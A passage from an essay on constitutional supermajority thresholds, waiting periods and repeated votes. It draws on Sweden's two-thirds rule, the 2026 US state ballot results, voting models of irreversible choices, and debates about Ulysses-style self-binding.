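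A department at Umeå University objected that the rule limits the people's ability to get their way. The government agreed that to some extent it does, and therefore wanted the smallest departure from majority rule that would work. It rejected a press club's proposal for a three-quarters threshold because that would give too much power to a small minority, and it refused to make any part of the constitution unamendable. The first vote still requires only a simple majority, so that a government can launch a reform and use the election campaign to build support for it.

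The Sweden Democrats' objection is partly one a soft paternalist would make. In the motion *med anledning av prop. 2024/25:165 Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende*, Rubbestad and three party colleagues argue that the two votes and the election already ensure reflection and public debate, and that the new rule would let a fairly small minority block necessary, urgent or technical changes. Sweden puts a lot of detail into its fundamental laws, and the Riksdag had amended the Instrument of Government alone on 45 occasions since 1975. Rubbestad and his colleagues would reserve the two-thirds rule for the provisions at the core of democracy. Several university faculties had also suggested separate tiers. The government answered that the provisions work together, that it is hard to say which matter most, and that ranking them could weaken the rest.

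The party made a more partisan version of the argument in public. Fria Tider's *SD:s larm* quotes the party's claims that the Social Democrats would in practice get a veto and that stripping serious criminals of citizenship would become impossible. Neither claim has held up well so far. The Social Democrats have had 99 seats since the election, 18 fewer than the 117 needed to block an amendment. One week after the vote on the two-thirds rule, the Riksdag passed the citizenship amendment with 292 votes, more than the 233 that the new rule would have required.

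This doesn't show that the rule will rarely matter. The government argued similarly that a two-thirds rule shouldn't make the constitution rigid, because nearly all the amendments members have voted on since 1975 got more than two thirds. But the parties cast those votes when a minority could only delay a change or call for a referendum. Once 117 members can kill an amendment, they can demand something in return for letting it through. A party that used to vote Yes to an amendment it couldn't stop may now have reason to hold out.

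Until now, a third of the Riksdag that strongly opposed a change could stop it only by persuading voters to reject it. From April 2027, a third will be able to block a change without a popular vote.

### What American voters did in 2026

Swedish voters did not vote directly on their new threshold, but voters in several American states did. Edwards lists most of the 2026 results in *Voters approve two measures to expand the initiative and referendum process*, written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American politics.

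| State | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri (August) | Amendments proposed by citizens must win in every congressional district | Rejected |
| North Dakota | 60% for all constitutional amendments | Rejected |
| South Dakota | 60% for all constitutional amendments | Rejected |
| Utah | 60% for citizens' initiatives that create or raise taxes | Rejected |
| Missouri (November) | 80% of both chambers before legislators can propose changing or repealing what citizens have passed | Approved |
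| Iowa | Two thirds of legislators to raise income tax | Approved |

Missouri's proposed district rule could have been stricter than a supermajority, though it isn't one in the usual sense. If all eight of the state's congressional districts cast the same number of votes, a bare majority in one of them, just over 6% of the state's voters, could have defeated a proposal that everybody else supported. About 80% of voters rejected the rule. Kellogg (2026) reported in *Missouri voters reject Amendment 4* that citizens' amendments therefore still need only a simple statewide majority.

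Three months later, Missourians approved Amendment 6. KBIA's *Missouri voters support Amendment 6* reported close to 60% in favour with 94% of votes counted. Legislators now need 80% of each chamber, and then the voters' agreement, to change or repeal a measure that citizens have passed since 2010, so seven of the 34 senators can block a change. The amendment also forbids the legislature to require more than a simple majority for citizens' proposals. The 80% rule restricts legislators but not voters, who can still repeal such a measure through a new initiative.

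The results have several possible explanations. One is that voters want thresholds for politicians but not for themselves. Iowa's vote, reported by Byrne (2026) in *How statewide ballot measure results compare with candidate results*, also fits this explanation. If it is right, it would be awkward for anyone who justifies supermajorities as a people's way of binding itself, because the voters declined to bind themselves.

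Republican-controlled legislatures proposed all the rejected rules, in a year when Democrats did well nationally. In *Citizenship voting, unclaimed property issues pass* (Wetsch, 2026), the political scientist Julia Hellwege says that South Dakotans split largely along party lines. But Republicans won the state's other offices on the same day, so many of their voters must have rejected the 60% rule.

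Local disputes also mattered. Utah's legislators had fought for years over a 2018 initiative against gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. According to KPCW's *Utah voters reject Amendment B* (2026), critics of the 60% rule saw it as the legislature's response to losing that fight in court. Missouri's legislators had repealed a sick-leave law that voters had just passed and tried to undo the voters' protection of abortion. ProPublica quotes political observers who think Republicans there brought the backlash on themselves. Missourians could be angry about these actions without having any view on thresholds.

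Opponents spent almost $3.2 million in Utah, and the two sides together spent over $3 million in North Dakota. *Is It Time To Call The Legislature's Bluff?*, a post on the blog watchingnd by an opponent of the North Dakota rule, reports that the measure's sponsor blames deceptive advertisements for its defeat. Supporters wanted a 60% threshold to keep rich outsiders from buying their way into the constitution, but the blogger argues that a higher threshold makes campaigns more expensive, so only rich outsiders could still afford to win.

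Voters who are unsure may also vote No. On the same day, North Dakotans rejected an amendment to provide free school meals by about 2,900 votes, according to Orledge in *Voters Defeat Free School Meal Ballot Measure in North Dakota*. But this can't be the whole explanation, because South Dakotans approved two other amendments on the same ballot as the 60% rule, and in June North Dakotans had accepted a rule limiting each amendment to a single subject.

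Voters may dislike every kind of obstacle, not only supermajorities. Dura reports in *North Dakota voters defeat measures to legalize recreational marijuana, axe property tax* that in 2024 North Dakotans rejected a package that would have required citizens' amendments to pass both a primary and a general election. A repeated vote is a gentler device than a supermajority, but the package also required more signatures, and the result doesn't show which part voters disliked.

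Vote totals can't separate these explanations, and the longer record is mixed. Edwards counts 39 measures to restrict citizens' initiatives between 2000 and August 2026, of which voters approved 17. Floridians approved theirs. At most, the 2026 results show that a people will not reliably accept a threshold on its own decisions, particularly if the body proposing it stands to gain, so its consent can't be presumed.

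One South Dakotan who voted for the 60% rule told Wetsch that the constitution shouldn't change "at the drop of a hat". That is a good reason for a waiting period or a second vote, but a poor one for a 60% threshold, which would let 61% of voters change the constitution in a single day and stop 59% from changing it even over twenty years.

### Defences that are not paternalist

Most serious defenders of supermajorities argue that thresholds protect minorities, keep the law stable or produce better laws, not that they protect the majority from itself.

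Supporters of Utah's rule relied on the first of these, arguing that people in St. George, in the south of the state, shouldn't pay higher taxes for a cause in Salt Lake City. This isn't paternalism, because it protects some taxpayers from others. But the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg objects in *Counting the Many* (2014) that a supermajority rule helps whichever minority prefers the status quo, which may be a powerful group that benefits from it rather than a vulnerable one.

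Florida illustrates the objection. In 2008, two years after adopting the 60% rule, its voters banned same-sex marriage with 62% of the vote. The threshold failed to protect the minority the ban targeted, and it then made the ban harder to undo, because removing it from the constitution would also have taken 60%. Small and unpopular groups are the least likely to have 40% of voters on their side. A list of rights enforced by courts protects them more directly, although somebody still has to decide what goes on the list.

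Schwartzberg also objects on grounds of equality. Counting each vote as one expresses respect for each citizen's judgement, and a supermajority threshold gives extra weight to the judgement of those who oppose a change. For constitutional amendments she prefers what she calls complex majoritarianism, in which simple majorities decide but the procedure adds time and deliberation. This is close to combining a waiting period with a repeated vote.

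Stability is a serious argument for supermajorities, because people sign thirty-year mortgages and train for careers on the assumption that the basic rules will stay roughly the same. If opinion hovers around half, a bare majority could change a rule one year and change it back the next. An older concern is that the losers may not accept the result. Schwartzberg traces the two-thirds rule to the medieval church, which introduced it for papal elections in 1179 after a series of disputes. A rival with less than a third of the cardinals behind him would find it hard to claim that he had won.

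Majority rule can also produce cycles, as it did with Jackson and Yariv's three budgets. In 1988, the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved that a threshold of about 64% rules out such cycles if voters' preferences are spread regularly enough, with most people near the middle and fewer towards the extremes. This is a reason to require a supermajority when a proposal has many possible versions, but it has less force in a referendum with two options, where no cycle can arise.

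Requiring a second vote also provides stability, though less than a supermajority requirement does. If every change must win two votes held two years apart, laws can't be reversed every year. Anyone who defends a supermajority requirement has to want more stability than that, even where most people have long preferred something else.

The legal scholars John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport offer the most developed argument that supermajorities produce better laws in *Originalism and the Good Constitution* (2013). They defend the strict American procedure, which normally requires two thirds of both houses of Congress to propose an amendment and three quarters of the states to ratify it. They argue that a bad constitutional provision does great damage because it binds people for a long time. A provision that only one party likes will usually fail under a supermajority rule, so those that pass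 tend to be acceptable to many different groups. And because people know that a provision will be hard to repeal, they have to consider how it will treat them when they are out of power, which pushes them towards fair rules.

This last point is interesting for a soft paternalist because it implies that the threshold improves people's reasoning before they vote. Similarly, a buyer who knows that a purchase is final may think harder about it than one who has a fortnight to cancel. But if McGinnis and Rappaport are right, people reason better because the decision will be hard to undo, and that difficulty burdens those who later want to undo it.

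They regard the exclusion of women and most Black Americans from the American supermajorities of the eighteenth century as a serious failure that later amendments have largely corrected. Critics can reply that the same strict procedure made those corrections slow. The Constitution protected the slave trade until 1808, and women did not get the vote nationwide until 1920. A supermajority threshold blocks good changes as well as bad ones, so its value depends on how good the existing rules are.

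The argument is also partly circular. A bad provision does lasting damage mainly because it takes a supermajority to remove it. If a simple majority could repeal an amendment after two votes and an election, a mistake would do less harm, and there would be less need for strict requirements for adoption. McGinnis and Rappaport can answer that a right offers little protection if any patient majority can repeal it. That answer is strong for freedom of speech or the independence of judges, but much weaker for technical provisions of the kind Rubbestad had in mind and for most of what American states put in their constitutions, from the minimum wage to the taxation of property.

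## What a voting model says when one choice cannot be undone

When only one of two choices is final, there is a reason to be cautious about making it, however well people have thought it through. A country that regrets leaving a customs union may be able to rejoin only if every remaining member agrees, and on worse terms, whereas a state that regrets its minimum wage can vote again and repeal it.

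The reason is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open instead of making it irreversibly now. A firm that could build a dam this year or next loses a year's electricity by waiting, but it avoids being stuck with the dam if prices collapse. *Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2019) applies the idea to an electorate that votes repeatedly on the same question.

### Staying or leaving, year after year

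In the model, a country votes every year on whether to leave, say, a customs union. Staying gives each voter half a point that year. After the country leaves, each voter gets one point in years when being outside suits her and nothing in other years. Being outside suits a share *p* of voters in any given year, and *p* changes from year to year with the state of the economy, a refugee crisis or a pandemic. Before voting, everyone knows this year's *p* and whether being outside would suit her this year. If the country stays, it votes again the next year, but if it leaves, there are no more votes.

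If rejoining were as easy as leaving, the country should follow the majority each year, because the average voter gets *p* outside and one half inside. When leaving is final, a planner who wants the highest average for all voters must also consider later years. Let *d* be the discount factor, the weight on next year relative to this one. Let L be the average value of being outside from next year on, and S the value of being inside with the choice still open.

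1. Leaving now gives *p* + *d*L, and staying gives 1/2 + *d*S. Leaving is better if *p* is above 1/2 + *d*(S − L). Call this threshold *p**.
2. To find S − L, imagine two identical countries next year, one outside the union and one inside. The one outside gets *p* + *d*L. The one inside can leave and get exactly the same, or stay and get 1/2 + *d*S, which by step 1 equals *p** + *d*L.
3. So the country inside is better off by *p** − *p* if next year's *p* turns out below the threshold, and no better off otherwise.
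4. Averaging over all the values *p* might take gives S − L = E[max(0, *p** − *p*)], where E stands for the average. Therefore *p** = 1/2 + *d* × E[max(0, *p** − *p*)].

Moldovanu and Rosar arrive at the same equation. Its last term, the option value, is positive, so the planner always wants more than a simple majority to be gainers before it chooses to leave.

Suppose *p* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. It then falls below *p** with probability *p**, and when it does, the average shortfall is *p**/2. The equation therefore becomes *p** = 1/2 + *d* × *p**²/2, and its solution is *p** = (1 − √(1 − *d*))/*d*.

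| Discount factor | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gainers needed to leave | 59% | 67% | 76% | 82% |

The more people care about the future, the higher the bar for leaving. If fewer than half of voters gain in an average year, the planner never wants to leave once the discount factor *d* exceeds 1/(2(1 − *m*)), where *m* is the average of *p*. If *m* is 40%, this happens when *d* is above 0.83, which most people would call ordinary patience.

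### A rush that nobody wants

Even so, voters in such a country may not choose to stay, because of what they expect one another to do.

Suppose the share of voters who would gain from being outside is 20% in half of all years, 55% in four years out of ten, and 80% in one year out of ten, so the average is 40%. The discount factor is 0.95. If the country never leaves, each voter gets half a point a year, which adds up to 10 after discounting. If it leaves now, a voter who gains this year gets one point at once and an average of 0.4 in each later year, which adds up to 8.6. So even the voters who would gain this year would prefer the country to stay for good.

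Suppose such a voter thinks the others will vote for whatever suits them in the year of the vote. The table shows what she expects from staying this year, given this and other beliefs about how they will vote.

| What she expects | Points if the country stays this year | Points if it leaves now |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will ever vote to leave | 10 | 8.6 |
| Others vote short-sightedly, simple majority | 8.4 | 8.6 |
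| Others vote short-sightedly, 60% needed to leave | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| Others vote short-sightedly, 60% makes either result final | 9.8 | 8.6 |

Under simple majority, short-sighted voters will take the country out in the next year in which 55% or 80% gain, which happens in half of all years. A voter who would gain this year therefore expects that if she holds back, she will miss a good year and the country will leave soon anyway. So she votes to leave, and because the other gainers reason the same way, the country leaves, as she expected.

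Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no voter can do better by changing only her own behaviour. Staying is stable if voters expect each other to vote for it. Caring more about the future does not necessarily prevent the rush. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying for good is worth 50 points in this example and the rush about 40, but a voter who expects the rush still does best to join it.

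A campaigner can encourage the bad expectation. Nigel Farage, who led the UK Independence Party, warned before the Brexit referendum that a 52–48 win for Remain would be "unfinished business". Moldovanu and Rosar imagine a campaigner who tells voters that he will keep coming back until he wins, so they may as well leave now and enjoy the benefits. That would give even voters who would prefer never to leave a good reason to vote Leave.

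Voters in the model behave as if their own vote decided the result, since otherwise they would have no reason to think this far ahead. Real voters may be short-sighted for simpler reasons. That would make the rush more likely, though they would be making a mistake that voters in the model do not make.

### Asking for more votes, or for more than one

If voters vote short-sightedly whatever the rule, a supermajority moves the country's threshold from one half towards *p**. If a rush is possible, a high enough threshold can also remove the reason for it. In the example, under a 60% rule, short-sighted voters would choose to leave in only one year in ten, so staying is worth 9.0 points and gainers prefer it. They then vote to stay even in a year when 80% of voters are gainers. The rule works by changing what voters expect, without having to overrule a majority.

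A supermajority rule delays leaving even when leaving would be a good idea. With *p* spread evenly, short-sighted voters leave after two votes on average under simple majority, three under a two-thirds rule and about four under a 76% rule. The planner wants some of that delay to prevent a rush to leave, but too high a threshold wastes years.

Moldovanu and Rosar find that the second error can do much more harm. As the discount factor approaches one, the loss from the rush grows without limit. The loss from too high a threshold stays below one point in a country where leaving suits most people in most years, because some voters who lose from leaving this year vote for it anyway, fearing that the country will otherwise be stuck inside for a very long time. That is a lot to expect of people who are about to lose, so the finding that high thresholds do limited harm seems weaker than the finding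 that low ones can do great harm.

Choosing the right threshold also requires knowing how opinion will swing. In *Britain's democratic failure*, Rogoff (2016) proposed a rule that needs less fine-tuning, under which leaving the European Union would have required two popular votes at least two years apart and then a 60% vote in the House of Commons. Leave had won with the support of only 36% of eligible voters, and he thought a majority for such a step should at least be "demonstrably stable".

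Moldovanu and Rosar model the popular-vote part of this proposal, which allows leaving only after majorities in two consecutive votes. Nobody can gain this year's point at the first vote, because the country can't leave this year whatever the result, so voters compare only the futures. In the example, they all see that approving exit at the first vote leads to a worse future than rejecting it, so they reject it. The rush disappears whether each vote needs a simple majority or a larger one.

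Requiring two votes delays a country that should sometimes leave. Suppose 80% of voters would gain from leaving in half of all years and 40% in the others. With one vote and a simple majority, the country leaves after two votes on average. If leaving requires two majorities, everyone lets the first vote pass and the second decides. If the second falls in a 40% year, the country starts again, so leaving takes four votes on average. A higher threshold makes starting again more likely, which is why two simple majorities often do better than two supermajorities.

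This result depends heavily on the assumption that whether a voter gains this year is unrelated to whether they gain next year. That assumption is why the first vote in the model is unanimous, unlike any real first vote. Most of Nevada's proposals got a similar share of the vote both times. If this year's gainers expect to gain next year as well, they will vote Yes at the first vote because they expect to benefit from the proposal, and the two-vote rule will lose much of its power to prevent a rushed decision.

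The remaining remedy makes either result final if it wins a set share of the vote, and repeats the vote if neither does. With a threshold of 55%, Britain would have voted again after the 51.9% for Leave in 2016, and Quebec after its narrow rejection of sovereignty in 1995. Scotland's 55.3% vote against independence in 2014 would have been final, as would Montenegro's 55.5% vote to leave its union with Serbia in 2006, which was held under an actual 55% rule.

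The rush becomes much less attractive because staying might now become permanent. In a year when 80% of voters lose from leaving, they can close the question for good, so a gainer who votes to stay has a fair chance of never facing an exit. In the example, staying rises to 9.8 points. This result holds whatever the size of the margin, if people care enough about the future. In *Brexit*, the version published in *Games and Economic Behavior*, Moldovanu and Rosar (2021) leave out the two-vote rule and recommend this one, partly because it treats the two sides more alike.

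In a country that should sometimes leave, a rule that lets a clear win for either side settle the question avoids the forced restart of the two-vote rule. A closely divided country could vote for years, though, and the model ignores the cost of holding votes. Voters who would lose from leaving this year may also want to keep the choice open for later, so they must stop Remain from winning too clearly. In the best equilibrium, just enough of them vote Leave to make the two sides exactly level. It is hard to imagine an electorate managing that, and if it failed, a clear Remain win in a year that was bad for leaving might close the question for ever by accident.

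Finally, somebody has to make the promise that a result is permanent believable. Farage said that a two-thirds win for Remain would end the matter, but he could not have committed later campaigners to that, and Britain's Parliament cannot stop a later Parliament from calling another referendum.

### When the chance to wait does harm

The option to wait never hurts a single investor, since he can always invest at once. But Messner and Polborn (2012) show in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* that it can leave a group worse off.

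The model covers two years. A project costs every voter an amount *c* each year, and each year it gives a voter a benefit of 1 or 0 with equal chance. The group can adopt the project permanently now or vote on it again next year, when each voter will know her new benefit. The cost *c* varies by project and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose a large group votes on an expensive project with *c* = 0.8. A voter who benefits this year gains 0.2 now and expects to lose 0.3 next year, so she expects to lose 0.1 overall. If the vote were final, she would vote No, and so would everybody else. But under simple majority, if the project fails this year, it has about an even chance of passing next year, which would give her an average loss of 0.15. She would rather lose 0.1, so, as in the earlier rush, she votes Yes to a project that she expects to lose from.

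Cheap projects have the opposite problem. With *c* = 0.2, a voter who doesn't benefit this year loses 0.2 now and expects to gain 0.3 next year. She would accept this net gain of 0.1 in a final vote, but waiting is worth 0.15 to her, so she votes No. A project from which everyone expected to gain may therefore fail twice.

Simple majority is the best rule in this model if the group can't wait. If it can wait, the best threshold lies between 7/11, or about 64%, and roughly two thirds, and simple majority becomes the worst rule, worse even than unanimity. In a large divided group, hardly anything can win two thirds next year, so people have little to gain or lose by waiting, and they judge the project by what they now expect from it.

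But the two-thirds rule also stops worthwhile projects on which the group is divided. Messner and Polborn prove that, with more than five voters, a group that must decide once by simple majority does better on average than a group that can wait, even if the second group uses the best single threshold. In their model, then, the option to delay can do harm.

They also found that the harm can be avoided by setting a threshold close to a simple majority for the first vote and one of at least 7/11 if a rejected project comes back. With the best pair of thresholds, the option to wait no longer does harm. Ireland's second referendum on the Treaty of Lisbon, with 67%, would have cleared the higher threshold, while the second on the Treaty of Nice, with just under 63%, would have narrowly missed it. Messner and Polborn doubt that such a rule is usually workable, because nobody can say objectively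 whether a revised proposal is new or essentially the old one. The Irish governments, for example, could have argued that their added guarantees made the second proposals new.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The high thresholds for leaving come from assuming very large swings, with *p* equally likely to be 5% or 95%, which describes no country's voters. If *p* were equally likely to fall anywhere between 45% and 55%, and the discount factor were 0.95, the threshold would be 53% instead of 82%. Swings as large as those in most of Nevada's repeated votes would justify a threshold of about 54%. To justify a 60% rule, the share of gainers would have to range from about 34% to 66%.

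Waiting is worth most to people whose circumstances will soon change, so the threshold also depends on the speed of change. If *p* can take any value but changes only once in ten years, the weight on the next period is 0.95 to the tenth power, about 0.6, and the threshold drops from 82% to 61%.

Moldovanu and Rosar find that a supermajority becomes more useful if this year's gainers are likelier to gain next year, because they become keener to leave and a rush to leave can become the only equilibrium. Messner and Polborn find that such persistence lowers the best threshold towards one half. The two results are compatible because Moldovanu and Rosar keep the swings in the total share of gainers as large as before, while in Messner and Polborn's model more persistence leaves less to learn by waiting. In both models, simple majority is best in the extreme case where the same people gain for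 ever.

Both models assume that people learn about the future without trying the change. But in a 1991 model by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik, people find out who benefits from a reform only by adopting it, and this biases majority voting towards the status quo. A country unsure how its hospitals would cope outside a customs union could learn something from neighbours that had left. If none had left, it would learn little by staying another year.

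The division into one final and one open choice is never exact. Britain could apply to rejoin the European Union, though perhaps without the special terms it used to have. Staying can also become harder to undo, if the union's members agree on further treaties that are hard to leave. Chan and Suen (2012), in *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?*, study a group in which either decision is final and members can keep collecting evidence before making one. They find a similar rush. One very impatient member may be ready to settle for either option at almost any moment, so a more patient member who leans towards one of them has reason to vote for it now, before the evidence shifts and the impatient member helps to pass the other. Under majority rule, one such impatient member can end the discussion almost at once. Requiring a supermajority prevents this, but discussions then tend to go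 on too long.

The easiest assumption to relax is that stakes are equal. In Moldovanu and Rosar's model, voters who benefit from leaving gain half a point and the others lose half a point. If the losers lost twice as much as the gainers gained, leaving would make the average voter better off only if more than two thirds gained, even if rejoining were easy. If the gainers gained twice as much as the losers lost, more than one third would be enough. The drafters of a constitution cannot measure the stakes of every proposal, so any fixed threshold will be too high for some and too low for others.

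Unequal stakes probably also explain Messner and Polborn's surprising finding that a supermajority remains the best rule even when the group can undo a project later. A two-thirds rule selects cheap projects, which nearly everyone expects to gain from, while a simple majority passes any project that suits half the voters, however much the rest lose. This argument is about the size of people's losses and has little to do with irreversibility. In Moldovanu and Rosar's model, where stakes are equal, a choice that voters can reverse needs only a simple majority. By that reasoning, option value supports a hurdle for leaving a customs union but not for adopting a minimum wage.

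### Caution without a mistake

Voters in Moldovanu and Rosar's model are calm and know who gains this year. They are uncertain about later years only because nobody could know more. In the rush, each voter acts sensibly on a correct belief about the others, yet they all end up with less than they could have had. A soft paternalist could not help them by informing them or giving them time to calm down.

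In that case everyone would agree beforehand to a rule that kept the country in. A supermajority then works like a contract in which each voter gives up the chance to take advantage of a good year on condition that the others do the same. Mill used this argument to defend a legal limit on working hours in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). If all workers wanted a nine-hour day but each had to work ten as long as the others did, the law would "give effect to" their judgement rather than overrule it. Enforcing what people want but cannot get by acting separately is not paternalism, soft or hard.

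The case is different where the planner would sometimes leave. Take the evenly spread *p* with a discount factor of 0.75, which gives a threshold of two thirds. If 55% gain this year, each of them would get half a point from leaving now. The option to decide later is worth only a sixth of a point to them, so a two-thirds rule leaves each of them a third of a point worse off. The other 45% are each better off by two thirds of a point. The model justifies the rule because the total gain to the 45% is larger than the total loss to the 55%. The rule isn't paternalism toward the 55% either, because it holds them back for the sake of other people, although they may reasonably ask why they should bear that loss.

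The same threshold would become paternalist if the people who set it did so because they thought voters overlook the value of keeping a choice open. Rogoff gives both kinds of reason in his article. He worries about the irreversible step itself, but he also says that the British did not know what they were voting on, and he expects some of them to feel buyer's remorse. In a 2024 preface to *Britain's Democratic Failure*, he puts more weight on stability. Whether Brexit was right or wrong, he writes, a radical change should have a mandate that can survive normal swings in elections. A leaflet explaining option value could help a voter who has overlooked it, whereas a 60% rule treats her the same as a voter who has considered it carefully.

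The option to leave later is also valuable only if voters can use it. Voters in Moldovanu and Rosar's model may leave in any later year, and the whole case for making them stay now depends on that. If a government required a 60% vote to leave a customs union and then refused another referendum for twenty years, it would close off the choice that the threshold was meant to preserve.

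## Does it matter that a people binds itself?

Holding voters to a rule isn't paternalism if all of them would accept it in advance, as they might if they foresaw a rush to leave a customs union. Few constitutional rules have that much agreement. Their defenders usually appeal to consent that a people gave once, perhaps long ago, and use Homer's story of Ulysses and the Sirens to explain why it still counts.

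In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and live, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to ignore him if he begs for release. He does beg, and they keep him tied until the ship is out of earshot. The political argument runs as follows:

1. Ulysses agreed to the ropes, so his crew respected his will when they ignored his pleas.
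2. A people that adopts a waiting period, a repeated vote or a supermajority agrees to it as Ulysses agreed to the ropes.
3. So officials who apply the device against a later majority respect the people's will.

Few people would deny the first premise, but its plausibility depends heavily on the details of Ulysses's case. He gave the order himself, and it bound only him. He knew what danger was coming and how it would affect him. The crew had nothing to decide, since he had told them what to do and when to stop.

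Elster, in *Ulises revisitado*, an essay on constitutions and self-binding, retells a modern case. A cashier called Jeannette has just received her weekly pay when someone invites her to a party where people will be smoking crack. She works out how much she needs for rent and food, gives that money to a friend and tells her not to return it before Monday, however hard Jeannette begs. The friend is doing what Jeannette wants if she refuses on Saturday night, but she is stealing if she still refuses on Tuesday.

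The second premise is much harder to defend. *Ulysses Unbound* quotes an early version of the comparison from the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who applied it to kings. He wrote that kings usually instruct their judges to enforce the law even against the king's own later commands, so a judge who disobeys such a command is carrying out the king's original intention. This works for a king because he is one man, but among millions of people, those who impose a constraint may not be those it later binds.

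### Who ties whom

Elster helped popularize the comparison. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he suggested that voters who can dismiss their representatives only at fixed elections could be seen as protecting themselves from their own impulsiveness. He also questioned the idea of a society binding "itself".

In the later essay, Elster writes that he took the comparison more seriously than it deserved. No electorate ever decided to give up the power to dismiss its representatives at will, and politicians' motives probably explain fixed terms better than voters' motives do. He quotes his mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster finds this too extreme, but closer to the truth than the view that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making.

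One of his examples comes from the French Revolution. In the summer of 1789, Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was meeting. The assembly remembered this, and its constitution of 1791 barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature unless the legislature requested or allowed it. The clause restrained the king, who had no part in adopting it.

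His other example is closer to a supermajority rule. Suppose 51% of a constituent assembly want strong protection for property but expect to become a minority. They can write the protection into the constitution by simple majority and require 67% to remove it. They give up nothing they want, and they bind the other 49% and everyone who comes later. In 2026 Missouri's voters behaved much as Seip would have predicted when they accepted a threshold for their legislators after refusing one for themselves. The Riksdag never asked Swedish voters about its two-thirds rule.

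Hungary's constituent assembly bound itself in 1989 and 1990 by creating a constitutional court that could strike down parliament's own laws. Elster (2009), in *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, concludes that neither "they bind themselves" nor "they bind others" adequately describes legislatures that write constitutions, though each is partly right.

Elster accepts that a restraint can do people good whoever wrote it and for whatever reason. Requiring two successive parliaments to pass an amendment, for instance, may stop a people from abandoning its long-term plans, although he is sure that nobody introduced the requirement with that aim. But defending a restraint only by the good it does gives up the consent on which the Ulysses argument rests, and a restraint that does people good without their agreement can fairly be called paternalism.

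In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), the American legal scholar Stephen Holmes defends constitutional rules without assuming that anyone is weak or excited. He compares them to the rules of grammar, which restrict speakers but also make it possible for them to say anything. People can't decide anything together until they have a procedure, and they can't keep reopening it. On this view, a generation that settles the procedure helps the next one.

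This is a strong argument for having settled rules about who votes, when, and how officials count the votes. It doesn't show that the threshold should be 60%, since a 50% threshold is just as settled. It also supports less protection for these rules than constitutions usually give. To stop a majority that is about to lose from rewriting the voting rules, it would be enough to let any change take effect only after the next election.

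### Drunk, or just of another opinion

Jeremy Waldron thinks the comparison with Ulysses fails even when the people who are bound are the same people who did the binding. In *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998), which he reworked as a chapter of *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he points out that Ulysses under the spell has temporarily lost his judgement, as he knew he would, rather than formed a rival opinion about the sirens. The same is true of Jeannette on Saturday night. But citizens who reject what an earlier majority decided about abortion or property have usually thought about the issue and disagree.

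Waldron imagines a woman who, after wavering for months between religious views, settles on one. She locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key, telling her never to return it. A few weeks later, she has new doubts and asks for the key. If the friend refuses, the friend is taking sides in the woman's argument with herself, not protecting her true self from a seizure. The friend has no better reason to side with the earlier view than with the later one. Waldron therefore rejects Ulysses as a model for cases like this.

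The objection to calling this self-binding is stronger for a whole people than for one person, because the earlier and later views mostly belong to different people. In 2002, two thirds of Nevada's voters banned same-sex marriage in the state constitution, and in 2020, 62% repealed the ban. If repeal had required two thirds, the ban would still be there. Anyone defending that rule as self-binding would have to claim that the voters of 2002 judged soundly and those of 2020 had lost their judgment, like Ulysses hearing the Sirens, and nothing about the two votes supports that claim.

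In *Ulysses Unbound*, a magazine essay adapted from a November 2025 lecture, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Everyone in the story knows about the sirens, but in politics each side thinks they are singing to the other.

David Estlund gives one of the two main replies in defense of constitutional limits. He argues that Waldron's premises may undermine majority rule too, because people disagree about procedures as deeply as they do about rights. If power is legitimate only when nobody can reasonably object to its basis, such disagreement leaves no legitimate power at all. Waldron never states his standard in quite those terms, so he may be able to avoid this conclusion. He still needs to explain why disagreement discredits a 60% rule but not a 50% rule. May's theorem gives him part of an answer, since only simple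 majority rule treats all voters alike and both options alike.

The second reply comes from the legal philosopher Wil Waluchow. In *Constitutions as Living Trees: An Idiot Defends* (2005), he finds considerable truth in the comparison with Ulysses, even though people disagree deeply about what rights require. Responsible people know that they reason under pressure and with partial evidence, and they can welcome a check on their decisions without thinking of themselves as predators. This makes it reasonable to adopt a check, but it doesn't give people in 2020 a reason to favour the voters of 2002.

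### Does the objection reach a mere delay?

Waldron seems to think that it largely doesn't matter. According to the philosopher János Kis in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), Waldron holds that panics and temptations are short and that some delaying procedure could easily deal with them while leaving majority rule intact. Kis mentions this as a preliminary point, but it is the most important one for waiting periods.

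Setting a permanent threshold means answering Pelc's question in advance. If 57% want a change and the rule blocks it, the earlier decision prevails, whether the 57% are panicking or have thought about it for twenty years. A six-month wait followed by a second vote doesn't require an answer in advance, because a majority that was panicking will probably have shrunk by then, and one that simply disagrees with the earlier decision will win again.

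Ulysses' ropes and Jeannette's arrangement were both delays, so neither is evidence about a restraint with no end. The woman with the theology books made a permanent arrangement, which is partly why it seems wrong to hold her to it. If she had asked her friend to keep the key for a week, few people would object to the friend doing so.

The objection still has some force against delays. People who have thought carefully lose time to a rule that treats them as possibly hasty, and the earlier decision stays in force meanwhile. A longer wait comes closer to deciding that the earlier view was right. A delay also doesn't help against a lie that nobody refutes, because the lie still misleads people when the wait ends.

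Bulgaria's constitution, as Elster describes it, combines delay and supermajority in an unusual way. An amendment needs the votes of three quarters of all members of parliament on three different days. If it gets less than that but more than two thirds, its supporters can bring it back after two to five months, and two thirds is then enough. A majority that waits therefore needs fewer votes. The threshold remains high, but Waldron would presumably prefer this to a rule under which persistence makes no difference.

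### Kis's attempt to do without Ulysses

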